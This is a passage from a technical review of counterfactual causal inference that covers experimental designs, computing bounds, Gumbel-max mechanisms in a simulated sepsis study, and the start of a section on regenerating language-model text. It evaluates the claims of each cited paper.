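| Men who do not | 0% | 70% |
| Women who want it | 27% | 0% |
| Women who do not | 100% | 70% |

This experiment would show that men should get the treatment they want and that all women should take the drug. It would not require combining a trial with a survey, one of Dawid and Senn's concerns.

Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. Even if an antidote reversed a drug's effects, the patient might have developed a tolerance, so a second test would in effect test a new unit. Their algorithm uses a causal diagram and a list of what the experimenter can do to determine whether the experimenter can draw samples from a given counterfactual distribution. They prove that its answer is always correct. An experimenter with the widest possible abilities can sample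 from every counterfactual distribution except those that require measuring the same variable in one unit under two different conditions.

An experimenter can, however, measure two different variables under different conditions. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college that uses one automated model to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships. Each model can infer an applicant's race only from the name. By giving each model a different name, the college can see the admission decision for an applicant of one race and the scholarship decision for the same applicant presented as another race. In simulations, about half of the classifiers trained with ordinary experimental measures of fairness still discriminated noticeably, while those trained with the counterfactual measure nearly always met the fairness requirement.

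Recording natural choices can also improve decisions. In another invented example, someone chooses each evening whether to use social media on a phone or a computer, and wants to stay within a daily time limit. They succeed on 65% of days if they follow their inclination and on 70% if they choose at random. Taking their inclination into account when choosing raises the rate to 75%, and also using the adverts that appear after a separate, randomised login raises it to 80%.

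Raghavan and Bareinboim present their result as an answer to the criticism that counterfactuals are untestable, and quote Dawid's statement that one can never observe them. The result refutes that statement as a general claim, but supports it for the shares of patients whom a drug saves or kills. These shares depend on the same patient's outcomes with and without the drug, and no experiment can sample both outcomes together, whatever the causal diagram. The procedure also requires a correct diagram, and counterfactual randomisation is not always feasible.

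Later work keeps this boundary. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim (2025) define models whose assumptions concern only counterfactuals that such experiments can measure. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also distinguishes between defining a counterfactual and being able to measure it.

The experiment with patients' wishes would reveal the shares in Mueller and Pearl's example only because some of the survival rates are 0 or 100%. If 60% of the men who want the drug would survive with it and 20% would survive without it, the drug might kill anywhere from none to 20% of them.

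## A palliative care study, and bounds for larger causal diagrams

Most people dying of cancer would prefer to die at home, but most die in hospital. In *Impact on place of death in cancer patients*, Kern, Corani and colleagues (2020) looked for the reasons in the records of 116 patients who died in southern Switzerland in 2015 and 2016. Ninety died in hospital, 21 at home and five in a nursing home. The records were too few to support a model with dozens of factors, so Kern and colleagues relied largely on expert knowledge for the causal diagram and its probabilities.

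In *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023) used this network to compare three things a health service could change: whether the patient knows that death is near, whether the family knows, and whether the patient gets home assistance from Triangolo, a local association. They kept only the variables that had data and gave each of them two values. For each change, they computed the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which here is the share of patients who would die at home with the change and in hospital without it.

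The palliative care study assumes that the diagram already shows every confounder, so each variable has its own independent exogenous variable. It assumes nothing about the equations. The data were simulated from the network because the patients' records were not available. The results therefore describe the network and the expert opinion behind it, and are not a new test on patients.

| Possible change | Share who would die at home only with the change |
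|---|---|
| Assistance from Triangolo | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Patient's awareness | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Family's awareness | 0.06 to 0.10 |

Zaffalon and colleagues conclude that the health service should act on Triangolo first, and that offering it to all patients should reduce the number in hospital by 30%. The ranking follows from the table, but the 30% does not, because patients who already have Triangolo would gain nothing from an extension, and the calculation must also subtract any patients who would die at home only without it. Offering Triangolo to everyone is an intervention, so in a model without confounding its effect can be computed exactly from the data, without bounds.

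Kern and colleagues were also less optimistic about home care. In their version of the network, the family's preference had the largest influence on the place of death (51%). A full home care network, including specialist palliative care, changed the home death rate by only 6% when nobody knew what the patient and family wanted. Specialist care made a difference of 24% when both wanted a death at home. The two versions contain different variables, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason to check the diagram before funding the policy.

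### Finitely many states are enough

In the party example, four response types were enough, even though Bob's exogenous variable could have millions of values. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) proves a general version of this. If the endogenous variables in a causal diagram have finitely many values, then for every model with that diagram, there is another with the same diagram whose exogenous variables have finitely many states and which gives the same answer to every counterfactual question. Researchers call such a model canonical.

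The number of states an exogenous variable needs depends on a group of endogenous variables. The group starts with the variables that the exogenous variable affects, and grows by adding any that share an exogenous cause with a variable already in it, until there are none left to add. The number of states is the product of the numbers of response types of all the variables in the group. In the cholesterol trial, the exogenous variable that affects both taking the drug and improving needs 4 × 4 = 16 states, one for each kind of subject.

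In their second example, Z affects X and X affects Y, as before, but there are two exogenous variables: U₁, which enters the equations for Z and Y, and U₂, which enters those for X and Y. All three endogenous variables belong to one group because Y shares an exogenous cause with each of the others. Z has no endogenous cause and therefore has only two response types, while X and Y have four each, so U₁ and U₂ each need 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 states.

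This case is harder than Bob's because Y's response type depends on the combination of U₁ and U₂. The values of U₁ cannot be grouped by the response they produce in Y, since the same value may produce different responses depending on the value of U₂. The theorem still guarantees that 32 states are enough for each of U₁ and U₂.

The number of states is finite but can be enormous. A response type specifies a variable's value for every combination of its causes' values. With k binary causes there are 2^k combinations, so a binary variable has 2^(2^k) response types.

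| Binary causes | Combinations of their values | Response types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

In the palliative care model, the exogenous variable for the place of death has 65,536 states. One more direct cause would have raised this to more than four billion.

### Why independent causes lead to polynomials

In the cholesterol trial, every observed proportion was a sum of unknown shares. With two independent exogenous variables, the share of units with a given pair of values is a product, P(u₁) × P(u₂). The observed proportions and the answer are then sums of these products, so finding the bounds means solving a polynomial program instead of a linear one.

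Linear programming works because any mixture of two solutions is also a solution. This is no longer true when the exogenous variables must be independent. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are both always 0 in one permitted model and both always 1 in another. In an equal mixture of the two models, each variable is 0 half of the time, but they always agree, so they are not independent. Without the mixing property, a search can stop at a solution that is only locally the best, as in Xie and Li's program.

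One option is to drop the independence assumption and let a single exogenous variable affect everything. The program is then linear and the bounds are valid, but they may be much wider. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives an example in which X affects W, W affects Y, and a hidden cause affects X and W but not Y. Y occurs in 40% of cases when W is 0 and in 60% when W is 1. The data on X and W bound the effect of X on W between −0.4 and 0.6. Since X affects Y only through W, its effect on Y is a fifth of that, between −0.08 and 0.12. If the hidden cause might also affect Y, the interval runs from −0.48 to 0.52, which is no narrower than it would be without measuring W.

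The narrow interval in this example still comes from a linear program, because the data fix the two rates for Y and only the shares of W's response types are unknown. The program is no longer linear if the question is how many units would have Y with X = 1 but not with X = 0. The answer then also depends on Y's response types, so the program multiplies their unknown shares by those of W's response types. Bellot extends the class of always-linear problems from *A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* with a test that decides, for any diagram with at most two hidden causes in each confounded group, whether one linear program yields the sharp bounds.

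Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification Under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, replace the diagram with just the variable order that the question implies, and let one exogenous variable affect all the variables. Their bounds are the narrowest possible under these weak assumptions. They also shrink the linear program by grouping response types that agree on both the data and the question. For admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, with gender, six departments and the admission decision, this grouping reduces the number of unknowns from 294,912 to 60.

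Using the order alone gives very wide intervals. One question in the Berkeley example is how admission would change if applicants were women instead of men but applied to the departments they would have chosen as men. With only the order, the effect is between −0.69 and 0.69. A diagram that researchers often use in fairness studies gives exactly 0.043, but that precision comes almost entirely from the diagram's assumptions about hidden causes.

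### Exact search, and why it can take too long

Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings*, solve the polynomial program itself. The user enters a question, assumptions and data, and the software solves the resulting program by branch and bound. It divides the space of possible exogenous probabilities into regions and solves an easier problem in each to get a limit that no model in that region can exceed. It then discards regions that cannot contain the best solution and divides the others further.

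A user can stop this process early and still have a valid interval, because the limits always lie on or outside the sharp bounds. The interval may be too wide, but it will not exclude a possible answer. However, the process can be slow. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) notes that the computation required by exact methods can grow rapidly with the number of variables and values, and that these methods may fail to converge in complex settings.

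Zaffalon and colleagues prove that computing bounds is NP-hard, which limits how much better software can help. A method that was fast in every case could also quickly solve a huge range of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Computing bounds is NP-hard even if one knows the equations and lacks only the exogenous probabilities, even for the effect of an intervention on a single variable, and even if no two variables in the diagram are connected by more than one path.

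The difficulty comes from the missing probabilities, not from counterfactuals as such. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) shows that with a complete model, the standard algorithms need at most roughly the square of the time for a counterfactual that they need for an ordinary query. This is because the twin network has at most about twice the treewidth of the original diagram, and treewidth, a measure of how interconnected a diagram is, determines the running time.

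### Sampling models that fit the data

Zhang and colleagues avoid the exact search by sampling. Their program starts with a guess at the model and assigns each unit in the data exogenous values that could have produced its record. It then draws new equations and exogenous probabilities given these assignments, and repeats both steps. Each round produces a complete model and so one answer to the counterfactual question. After about 4,000 rounds, the smallest and largest answers form the interval.

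In a simulation with a cause and an effect that share a hidden cause, 1,000 records were enough for the interval to match the known sharp bounds, 0 and 0.68. Zhang and colleagues also filtered data from a large stroke trial to create confounding, then estimated the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 3, if every patient received aspirin alone. The true value was 1.34. Their interval ran from 0.44 to 2.32, compared with 0.31 to 2.87 for an older method.

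The most demanding test had three variables with ten values each, so each exogenous variable needed 10 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²¹ states. Sampling is still feasible because 1,000 records occupy at most 1,000 states at any one time. The interval from 0.49 to 0.85 contained the true value of 0.64, but there were no exact bounds to compare it with.

The method requires a prior distribution over models. With unlimited data and draws, the ends of the interval converge to the sharp bounds as long as the prior rules nothing out. With 4,000 draws, the method guarantees only that the interval probably leaves out no more than 5% of the posterior probability, and this 5% can include the most extreme models, which determine the bounds.

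In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) do most of the computation in advance. They generate random canonical models, simulate a dataset from each, and train a neural network to predict the counterfactual answer from the dataset. For a new dataset, the network outputs a distribution of answers, whose range serves as the interval. With 100 records, the network took 9 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for Zhang and colleagues' sampler. Both methods' intervals contained the true answer in all 100 runs, and the network's were slightly narrower.

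Bellot and Dhir tested only pairs of binary variables, for which simple formulas already give the bounds. The experiment shows that a network can learn these bounds, but not that the approach works on problems that are hard for other methods. Training on larger diagrams would also require sampling canonical models with many more states.

### Expectation-maximisation from random starts

For the palliative care model, Zaffalon and colleagues used expectation-maximisation, a standard method for estimating the probabilities of unobserved variables. It works as follows:

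1. Choose random probabilities for the states of each exogenous variable.
2. For each record, compute how probable each exogenous state is, given that record. This is the abduction step from the first section.
3. Average these probabilities over all records, and use the averages as the new probabilities of the states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability of the data stops rising. Reject the result if the model does not reproduce the observed frequencies.
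5. Compute the counterfactual in the resulting model.
6. Start again from new random probabilities. The lowest and highest answers form the range.

In the party example, suppose Ann comes to half of the parties and each of Bob's four response types starts with a share of 25%. When Ann and Bob are both absent, Bob's type is either "never comes" or "follows Ann", and the two are equally probable at first. Calculating the type probabilities for the other three kinds of evening in the same way and averaging gives new shares of 25% for "never comes", 45% for "follows Ann", 5% for "does the opposite" and 25% for "always comes". Further rounds reduce the share of "does the opposite" to about 0.2%, which gives a probability of 89.1% that Bob would have come tonight if Ann had.

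A second run might start with 49% each for "follows Ann" and "does the opposite" and 1% for each of the other types. Its final model also fits the attendance rates exactly, but the answer is 98.9%. The two runs give a range from 89.1% to 98.9%, while the sharp bounds are 88.9% and 100%.

The range always lies inside the sharp bounds. Every accepted run gives a model that fits the data, so its answer is one of the possible answers. But the runs may not reach the most extreme models, so the range may exclude the true answer, unlike the range from an exact search stopped early.

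On 101 simulated models with 5 to 19 variables, fewer than 200 runs usually brought the error at the ends of the range below a tenth of the interval's width. Computing exact bounds was infeasible for most of these models, so Zaffalon and colleagues compared the results with those of more than 300 runs of the same method, slightly widened to allow for what the runs had missed. On a textbook network for lung disease, where exact bounds were available, 71 runs matched them to two decimal places for four of five possible causes of breathlessness. For the fifth, smoking, the runs gave a range of 0.24 to 0.51, while the exact bounds were 0.23 and 0.53.

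The palliative care ranges come from 160 runs, which took about 75 minutes. They deserve less confidence than these tests suggest, because no exogenous variable in the simulated models had more than 256 states. With 65,536 states, random starts may hardly differ from one another. If each start draws all the shares independently and rescales them to add up to 1, any given quarter of the response types will nearly always have a total share very close to 25%. Runs that start close together tend to give similar results, so the narrow range for Triangolo, 0.30 to 0.31, could be due to similar starts rather than narrow sharp bounds.

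Zaffalon and colleagues also give formulas for the probability that the range is close to the sharp bounds. In the simplest case, if ten runs all return the same answer, the probability that the quantity is identified is about 99%. But this assumes that the runs spread evenly over the true interval, which they would not do if their starting points were too similar.

### Can bounds fail because the equations are unknown?

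Zaffalon and colleagues argue that none of these methods can guarantee bounds without the structural equations, even with the right diagram, and that researchers have neglected this limit. Their example uses data on 700 patients from a paper by Mueller, Li and Pearl. Sex affects both treatment and recovery, treatment affects recovery, and there is no other confounding. The data imply that at most 1.5% of patients would recover with the treatment but not without it.

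They then suppose that recovery has only three of its sixteen possible response types, with probabilities that make the true share 15%. This restricted model gives every combination of sex, treatment and recovery a nonzero probability, so it could have produced the 700 records. If it did, the true share is ten times the upper bound of 1.5%.

The argument is valid, but the restricted model fits the records extremely badly.

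| | Recovered in the data | Recovery rate in the restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Men, untreated | 114 of 116 (98%) | 91% |
| Men, treated | 313 of 354 (88%) | 91% |
| Women, untreated | 13 of 120 (11%) | 53% |
| Women, treated | 1 of 110 (1%) | 47% |

If 47% of treated women recover, the chance that at most one of 110 recovers is less than 1 in 10²⁸. The table and the model's treatment rates imply that the 700 records are about 10⁶⁰ times less probable under the restricted model than under one that matches their frequencies. Zaffalon and colleagues call the data "not at all unlikely" under the restricted model because the ratio of two log-likelihoods is 0.71, but that ratio is a poor measure of how far apart the probabilities are.

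The bounds also hold when applied to the restricted model's own probabilities. Among men, 9% fail to recover without treatment, so treatment could help at most 9%. Among women, 47% recover with treatment, so it could help at most 47%. Weighting these limits by the shares of men (67%) and women (33%) gives an upper bound of about 22% for all patients, which is above the true value of 15%. A typical sample of 700 patients from this model would give an upper bound of about 20%.

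In an appendix, Zaffalon and colleagues accept that the problem disappears with unlimited data. The remaining problem is sampling error, which also affected the bounds for the cholesterol drug. Knowing the equations helps, because an analyst can use them to detect that a sample contradicts the model and to narrow the bounds. Without the equations, an analyst can still guard against a misleading sample by computing the bounds for every set of frequencies that is reasonably compatible with the data and reporting the widest interval.

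## Simulated sepsis patients, and choosing a mechanism by assumption

Searching over every mechanism that fits the data can take hours and still leave a wide interval of possible answers. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) instead picks one mechanism and justifies the choice by the kind of counterfactuals it rules out.

Oberst and Sontag wanted a way to check treatment policies before anyone uses them on patients. A policy is a rule for which treatment to give in each situation, and a computer can learn one from hospital records by looking for the rule with the highest expected reward, such as survival. They ask how each recorded patient would have fared under the learned policy. If the answer is that a patient who died would have lived, a doctor can read that patient's chart and judge whether this is believable.

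They describe the illness as a Markov decision process. At each step the patient is in one of finitely many states, and the state and the treatment together determine the probabilities of the next state. The structural equation is

next state = f(state, treatment, U),

with a fresh and independent U at every step. Records can supply the probabilities but, as with Bob's attendance, not f.

### Two layouts of the same probabilities

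A simple way to build f is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each category, with lengths equal to the probabilities. Draw U uniformly, and the outcome is the category whose segment contains it. But someone has to decide the order of the segments. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four categories:

| Category | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with treatment A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
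| Probability with treatment B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A patient received treatment A and ended up in category 2. Whether the segments run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 3, U must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under treatment B, that range belongs to category 3 in the first order and category 4 in the second, so the patient would certainly have ended up in category 3 or certainly in category 4, depending on the order. Both orders reproduce every probability in the table.

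The first answer seems odd. Switching from A to B makes category 3 less likely and leaves category 2 as likely as before, so it is hard to see why the switch would move anyone from category 2 to category 3.

### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag turn this intuition into a requirement, counterfactual stability. The outcome may change from i to j only if the change of treatment raises the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. Let p be the probabilities with the actual treatment and p′ those with the alternative. If we observed i, and

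p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ,

then the counterfactual outcome cannot be j.

In the example, the factor is 0 for category 1, 1 for category 2, 0.83 for category 3 and 2.5 for category 4. The patient in category 2 could therefore have stayed there or moved to category 4, but not to 1 or 3. With only two categories and two treatments, stability implies monotonicity, so it gives 8/9 for Bob.

### The Gumbel-max mechanism

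Stability is a condition on mechanisms, and one still needs a mechanism that meets it. Oberst and Sontag use a known trick for drawing random categories. For each category j, draw a number uⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), which has what statisticians call a standard Gumbel distribution. The outcome is the category with the largest total

log pⱼ + gⱼ.

Each category j is then chosen with probability pⱼ. The exogenous variable is the list of g's, which stays the same when the treatment changes.

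This mechanism is stable. If i won with the actual treatment, then log pᵢ + gᵢ was larger than log pⱼ + gⱼ. For j to win with the alternative, log p′ⱼ + gⱼ must be larger than log p′ᵢ + gᵢ. Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ, which is the condition for stability.

Suppose a drug raises blood pressure. Without it, a patient's pressure at the next step is low with probability 0.5, normal with probability 0.3 and high with probability 0.2. With it, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. One patient did not get the drug and had low pressure. What would that patient's pressure have been with the drug?

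We first need noise values that are consistent with the observation. One method is to draw many sets of noise and keep those for which "low" wins. A faster method uses the fact that the size of the winning total is independent of which category wins, and itself has a standard Gumbel distribution:

1. Draw the winning total, say 0.21, and assign it to "low".
2. Draw totals for the other two categories from their own Gumbel distributions, cut off at 0.21. Suppose these are −0.40 and −1.91.
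3. Subtract the log probabilities without the drug to recover the noise.
4. Add the noise to the log probabilities with the drug, and see which category wins.

| | Low | Normal | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total without the drug | **0.21** | −0.40 | −1.91 |
| Log probability without the drug | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Noise | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Log probability with the drug | −1.61 | −0.51 | −1.61 |
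| Total with the drug | −0.71 | **0.29** | −1.91 |

In this draw, the pressure would have been normal. Over many draws, it is low 40% of the time, normal 51% and high 9%. A new patient given the drug would have low pressure 20% of the time, so this patient's low pressure without the drug is evidence that they are prone to low pressure.

### The sepsis experiment

Oberst and Sontag tested the method on a simple simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. Doctors can give antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A patient goes home once all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, which gives a reward of +1. A patient with three or more abnormal signs dies, which gives a reward of −1. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose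 fluctuate more.

The simulated physicians follow the best possible policy, except that they take a random alternative action 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 of the physicians' patients for up to 20 steps each, then removed glucose and diabetes from the records. A program estimated the transition probabilities by counting and computed the best policy for the resulting model. They expected this policy to be poor because there was so little data and two variables were missing, and they wanted to know whether anyone could tell without trying it.

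They repeated the whole process 100 times, and did the same without hiding anything. The average rewards were:

| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Learned policy, as the model predicts | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Learned policy, true result | −0.27 | −0.19 |

The model predicted a large improvement, but the learned policy did much worse than the physicians. Hiding the two variables made the prediction more optimistic, but the policy was poor even when they were visible, probably because 1,000 patients are too few to estimate a model with 1,440 states. A standard check, which gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment matched the new policy, was too noisy to help.

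The counterfactual estimate of the average reward was just as optimistic as the model's own prediction. It had to be, because if we infer each patient's noise and average over all patients, we get back the original distribution of the noise, and with it the model's ordinary prediction. The choice of mechanism affects only how the predicted gains and losses are divided among the patients.

A doctor can inspect that division. Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual histories for each patient and compared the most common outcome with the observed one. About 10% of patients died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy.

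For one such patient, all five counterfactual histories match the record until the policy first chooses a different treatment, and then end in a quick discharge. The chart, which includes glucose, shows that this is wrong because the policy would have stopped all treatment several times while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Since most patients have normal glucose, the program had learned that patients usually go home if the other three signs are normal and treatment stops.

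This is a convincing use of counterfactuals, but it provides little support for the Gumbel-max mechanism in particular. The error was in the estimated probabilities, and other mechanisms would probably have flagged many of the same patients. Oberst and Sontag suggest studying how much the histories depend on the mechanism. That dependence matters more for claiming that a particular patient would have lived. Drawing new noise at every step is also a problem for such a claim, because diabetes lasts from one step to the next.

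### Stability leaves a range of answers

Oberst and Sontag knew of no other mechanism that satisfies stability and works for any set of probabilities, and left open whether one exists. Their own example shows that stability does not determine the counterfactual probability even when only two treatments are compared. For treatments A and B, the layout 1, 2, 4, 3 satisfies stability and gives category 4 a probability of 100%, while the Gumbel-max mechanism gives it 23%. Any other probability from 0 to 1 can also be obtained from some stable mechanism.

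The same method works for the blood pressure example. The table shows how probable each level would have been with the drug, for the patient whose pressure was low without it.

| Assumption | Low | Normal | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–40% | 20–100% | 0–40% |
| Stability | 40% | 20–60% | 0–40% |
| Gumbel-max mechanism | 40% | 51% | 9% |
| The drug never lowers anyone's pressure | 40% | 60% | 0% |

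Stability determines the first figure but not the other two. The assumption in the last row is the most natural one for a drug that raises blood pressure, but the Gumbel-max mechanism violates it. The mechanism implies that 23% of patients whose pressure would be high without the drug would have normal pressure with it. It treats "low", "normal" and "high" as unordered labels, so it cannot encode the assumption that a drug never lowers pressure.

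Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, make a similar objection. In their example, a treatment raises the chance of the best outcome and leaves the chance of the worst unchanged, yet stability still allows a patient who did fairly well without treatment to do badly with it. Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, propose an alternative assumption, counterfactual ordering, for treatments and outcomes that have a natural order. It implies that a higher treatment never leads to a lower outcome for the same unit, and they train neural networks to satisfy it. They leave the analyst to decide whether the assumption is reasonable for a given problem.

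Haugh and Singal also answer the open question, using a model of breast cancer. An insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's mammograms, and she later dies of the disease. A court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if she had had the scans. The true stage of the cancer is hidden, so the method first samples possible histories that fit her test results. It then searches for the mechanisms that minimize and maximize the probability. The same unknown mechanism operates every six months, which again makes the search a polynomial program.

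In one case the woman has a negative scan, then no scans, and dies without a diagnosis. The probability that scans would have saved her is above 85% under every mechanism, and the bounds are at most about 10 percentage points apart. Assuming stability narrows the gap to about 5 points. Since a gap remains, the Gumbel-max mechanism is not the only stable one. A different assumption, that better care never leads to a worse state, narrows the gap to about 1 point.

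In another case, doctors find the cancer and start treatment shortly before she dies. Death during treatment is rare in the model, so her death suggests an aggressive cancer that earlier scans might not have stopped. The lower bound is close to zero, and the interval is wide unless one adds an assumption. A court that knew only the Gumbel-max answer could not tell how much it depends on the choice of mechanism in each of the two cases.

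### Learning a mechanism that reduces variance

If the data cannot determine the mechanism, researchers can choose one for convenience. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) looks for the mechanism that makes estimated treatment effects least noisy.

They first show that the Gumbel-max mechanism changes outcomes more often than necessary. The probability that the outcome is i with both treatments is

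1 / (1 + the sum over all other j of the larger of pⱼ/pᵢ and p′ⱼ/p′ᵢ).

For category 2 in the four-category example, this is 1/5.2, or 0.19. Category 2 has a probability of 0.25 with either treatment, so another mechanism could keep every patient in it there. Across all categories, the Gumbel-max mechanism keeps the outcome the same at least half as often as the best mechanism for that pair of treatments. But Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single mechanism is best for every pair, even with three categories, so it makes sense to fit the mechanism to the comparisons one cares about.

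Their more successful design first assigns the unit to a hidden group at random, regardless of the treatment, then runs the Gumbel-max mechanism with probabilities specific to that group. A neural network sets these probabilities, which are constrained to average to the known ones across groups. The network is trained to make the difference in reward between the two treatments vary as little as possible from unit to unit.

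In a test where the reward rose steadily with the category number, the variance of this difference was 14.0 with the Gumbel-max mechanism and 8.8 with the learned one. Laying out the categories in order along a uniform random number gave 8.1, the lowest possible value. When the rewards followed no order, that layout had the highest variance of the three, at 0.91, compared with 0.50 for the Gumbel-max mechanism and 0.21 for the learned one. The lowest possible value was 0.11. The learned mechanisms also had lower variance than the fixed ones on single steps of the sepsis simulator.

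Lorberbom and colleagues acknowledge that one might call this way of choosing a mechanism unprincipled, since no experiment can confirm or reject the choice. They reply that it gives modellers freedom and responsibility, and that the training objective can also include principles such as stability. How good this reply is depends on the purpose. Every mechanism gives the same average effect, so if the aim is to estimate that average, a less noisy estimate is better. For a question about one patient, choosing a mechanism for its low variance amounts to assuming that the treatment affects everyone as evenly as possible, which would be badly wrong for a drug that saves some patients and kills others.

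### Bounds for sequences of decisions

One can also return to bounds over all mechanisms, if they are fast enough to compute. A Markov decision process with only 10 states and 2 treatments already has 10²⁰ response types. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that one can skip this enormous linear program when there is no confounding. Let o be the probability of the transition that we observed, and q the ordinary probability of the counterfactual one. For a different state or treatment, the sharp bounds on the counterfactual probability are

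- lower: (q − (1 − o)) / o, or 0 if this is negative
- upper: q / o, or 1 if this is larger.

For Bob, both o and q are 0.9, and the formulas give 8/9 and 1, as before.

These bounds are often wide, and the uncertainty accumulates over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore assume stability and add a second assumption, which they motivate with a three-state system. From state 0, the system moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. We observe it move from state 0 to state 1, and ask where it would have gone had it started in state 1.

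Without assumptions, the probability of each destination can be anything from 0 to 1, and assuming stability does not narrow this range. The Gumbel-max mechanism gives 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2. Lally and colleagues find this unreasonable because states 0 and 2 were equally probable alternatives to what happened, so the fact that neither occurred should not favour either. Their second assumption is that seeing an outcome cannot make it less probable in the counterfactual case, and that not seeing a possible outcome cannot make it more probable. This restores the ordinary probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, but it is as untestable as the assumption it supplements. They call it counterfactual monotonicity, though it differs from monotonicity as defined earlier because it concerns probabilities rather than the direction of an effect.

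In the sepsis simulator, the intervals averaged 0.140 wide without either assumption and 0.138 with both. In a more random environment, a grid with a goal to reach and a danger to avoid, the average width fell from 0.646 to 0.552. Lally and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are not too restrictive. But the averages exclude every transition whose upper bound is zero, so they may understate how much the assumptions rule out.

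The next step is to find a robust policy, the one whose actions would have given the best result in the worst case the bounds allow. For 100 random recorded histories in the sepsis simulator, the worst-case reward averaged 1,660 with the robust policy and −85 with the policy that is best under the Gumbel-max mechanism. The robust policy also had the higher worst-case average in the other four test environments. This is expected, because it is chosen to maximise the worst-case reward. When Lally and colleagues instead sampled mechanisms within the bounds, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average for a sepsis patient who had died, although neither policy reliably improved on the recorded history.

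A less debatable advantage of the formulas is that they were between 4 and 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max method, which has to draw many noise samples for every transition. For sepsis, the average time fell from 49 minutes to 11.

### When the probabilities are also uncertain

These bounds assume the transition probabilities are known, but the sepsis experiment failed partly because 1,000 records gave poor estimates of them. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) compute a confidence interval for every transition probability, then bound the counterfactual over all probabilities in the intervals and all mechanisms that satisfy their two assumptions.

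They tested this on the grid by asking what reward a better policy would have earned on recorded histories. The true average is 333, and the bounds computed from exact probabilities average 249 and 387. The bounds widen to 183 and 398 when the probabilities are estimated from 10,000 simulated histories, and to 241 and 389 with a million. Even at 10,000 histories, most of the width comes from the unknown mechanism, which more data cannot reduce.

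The method can also find the fewest actions that would have had to change to guarantee a given expected reward. In one recorded history on the grid, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept most counterfactual histories out of the fire, but none would have reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% would have reached it, even under an unfavourable mechanism. In a sepsis example, mortality falls as the method is allowed to change more treatments. Assuming the Gumbel-max mechanism often gives too few changes, because the result is then guaranteed only under that mechanism. The Gumbel-max approach also took 293 seconds on an aircraft navigation task, compared with 10 for the new bounds, and was too slow to run on sepsis.

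Most of these experiments used 100,000 simulated histories, compared with 1,000 patients in Oberst and Sontag's study. Both sets of bounds also assume no confounding, and Lally and colleagues leave the confounded case for future work. Hiding glucose and diabetes violates that assumption, because the simulated physicians used both to choose treatments. With those variables missing, more records would narrow the intervals around the wrong probabilities, and the bounds could still imply a safe discharge for a patient with dangerously low glucose.

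## Text from a language model, regenerated with the same random noise

The sepsis study had to estimate its probabilities from 1,000 records that left out two important variables. Neither problem arises with a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the text so far, and separate code, the sampler, draws one at random. Anyone who can run the network can read these probabilities exactly, but they don't determine how the sampler turns random numbers into a token.

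This matters if we ask what the model would have written, with the same random numbers, if the prompt had been different or someone had edited the network. The structural equation is

next token = f(probabilities, U),

with a fresh U at every position.

### Two samplers with the same probabilities

Suppose the next word of a story is "sea" with probability 0.6 and "storm" with probability 0.4, and that changing the prompt swaps these probabilities. With the original prompt, the model generated "sea". Which word would it have generated with the changed prompt?

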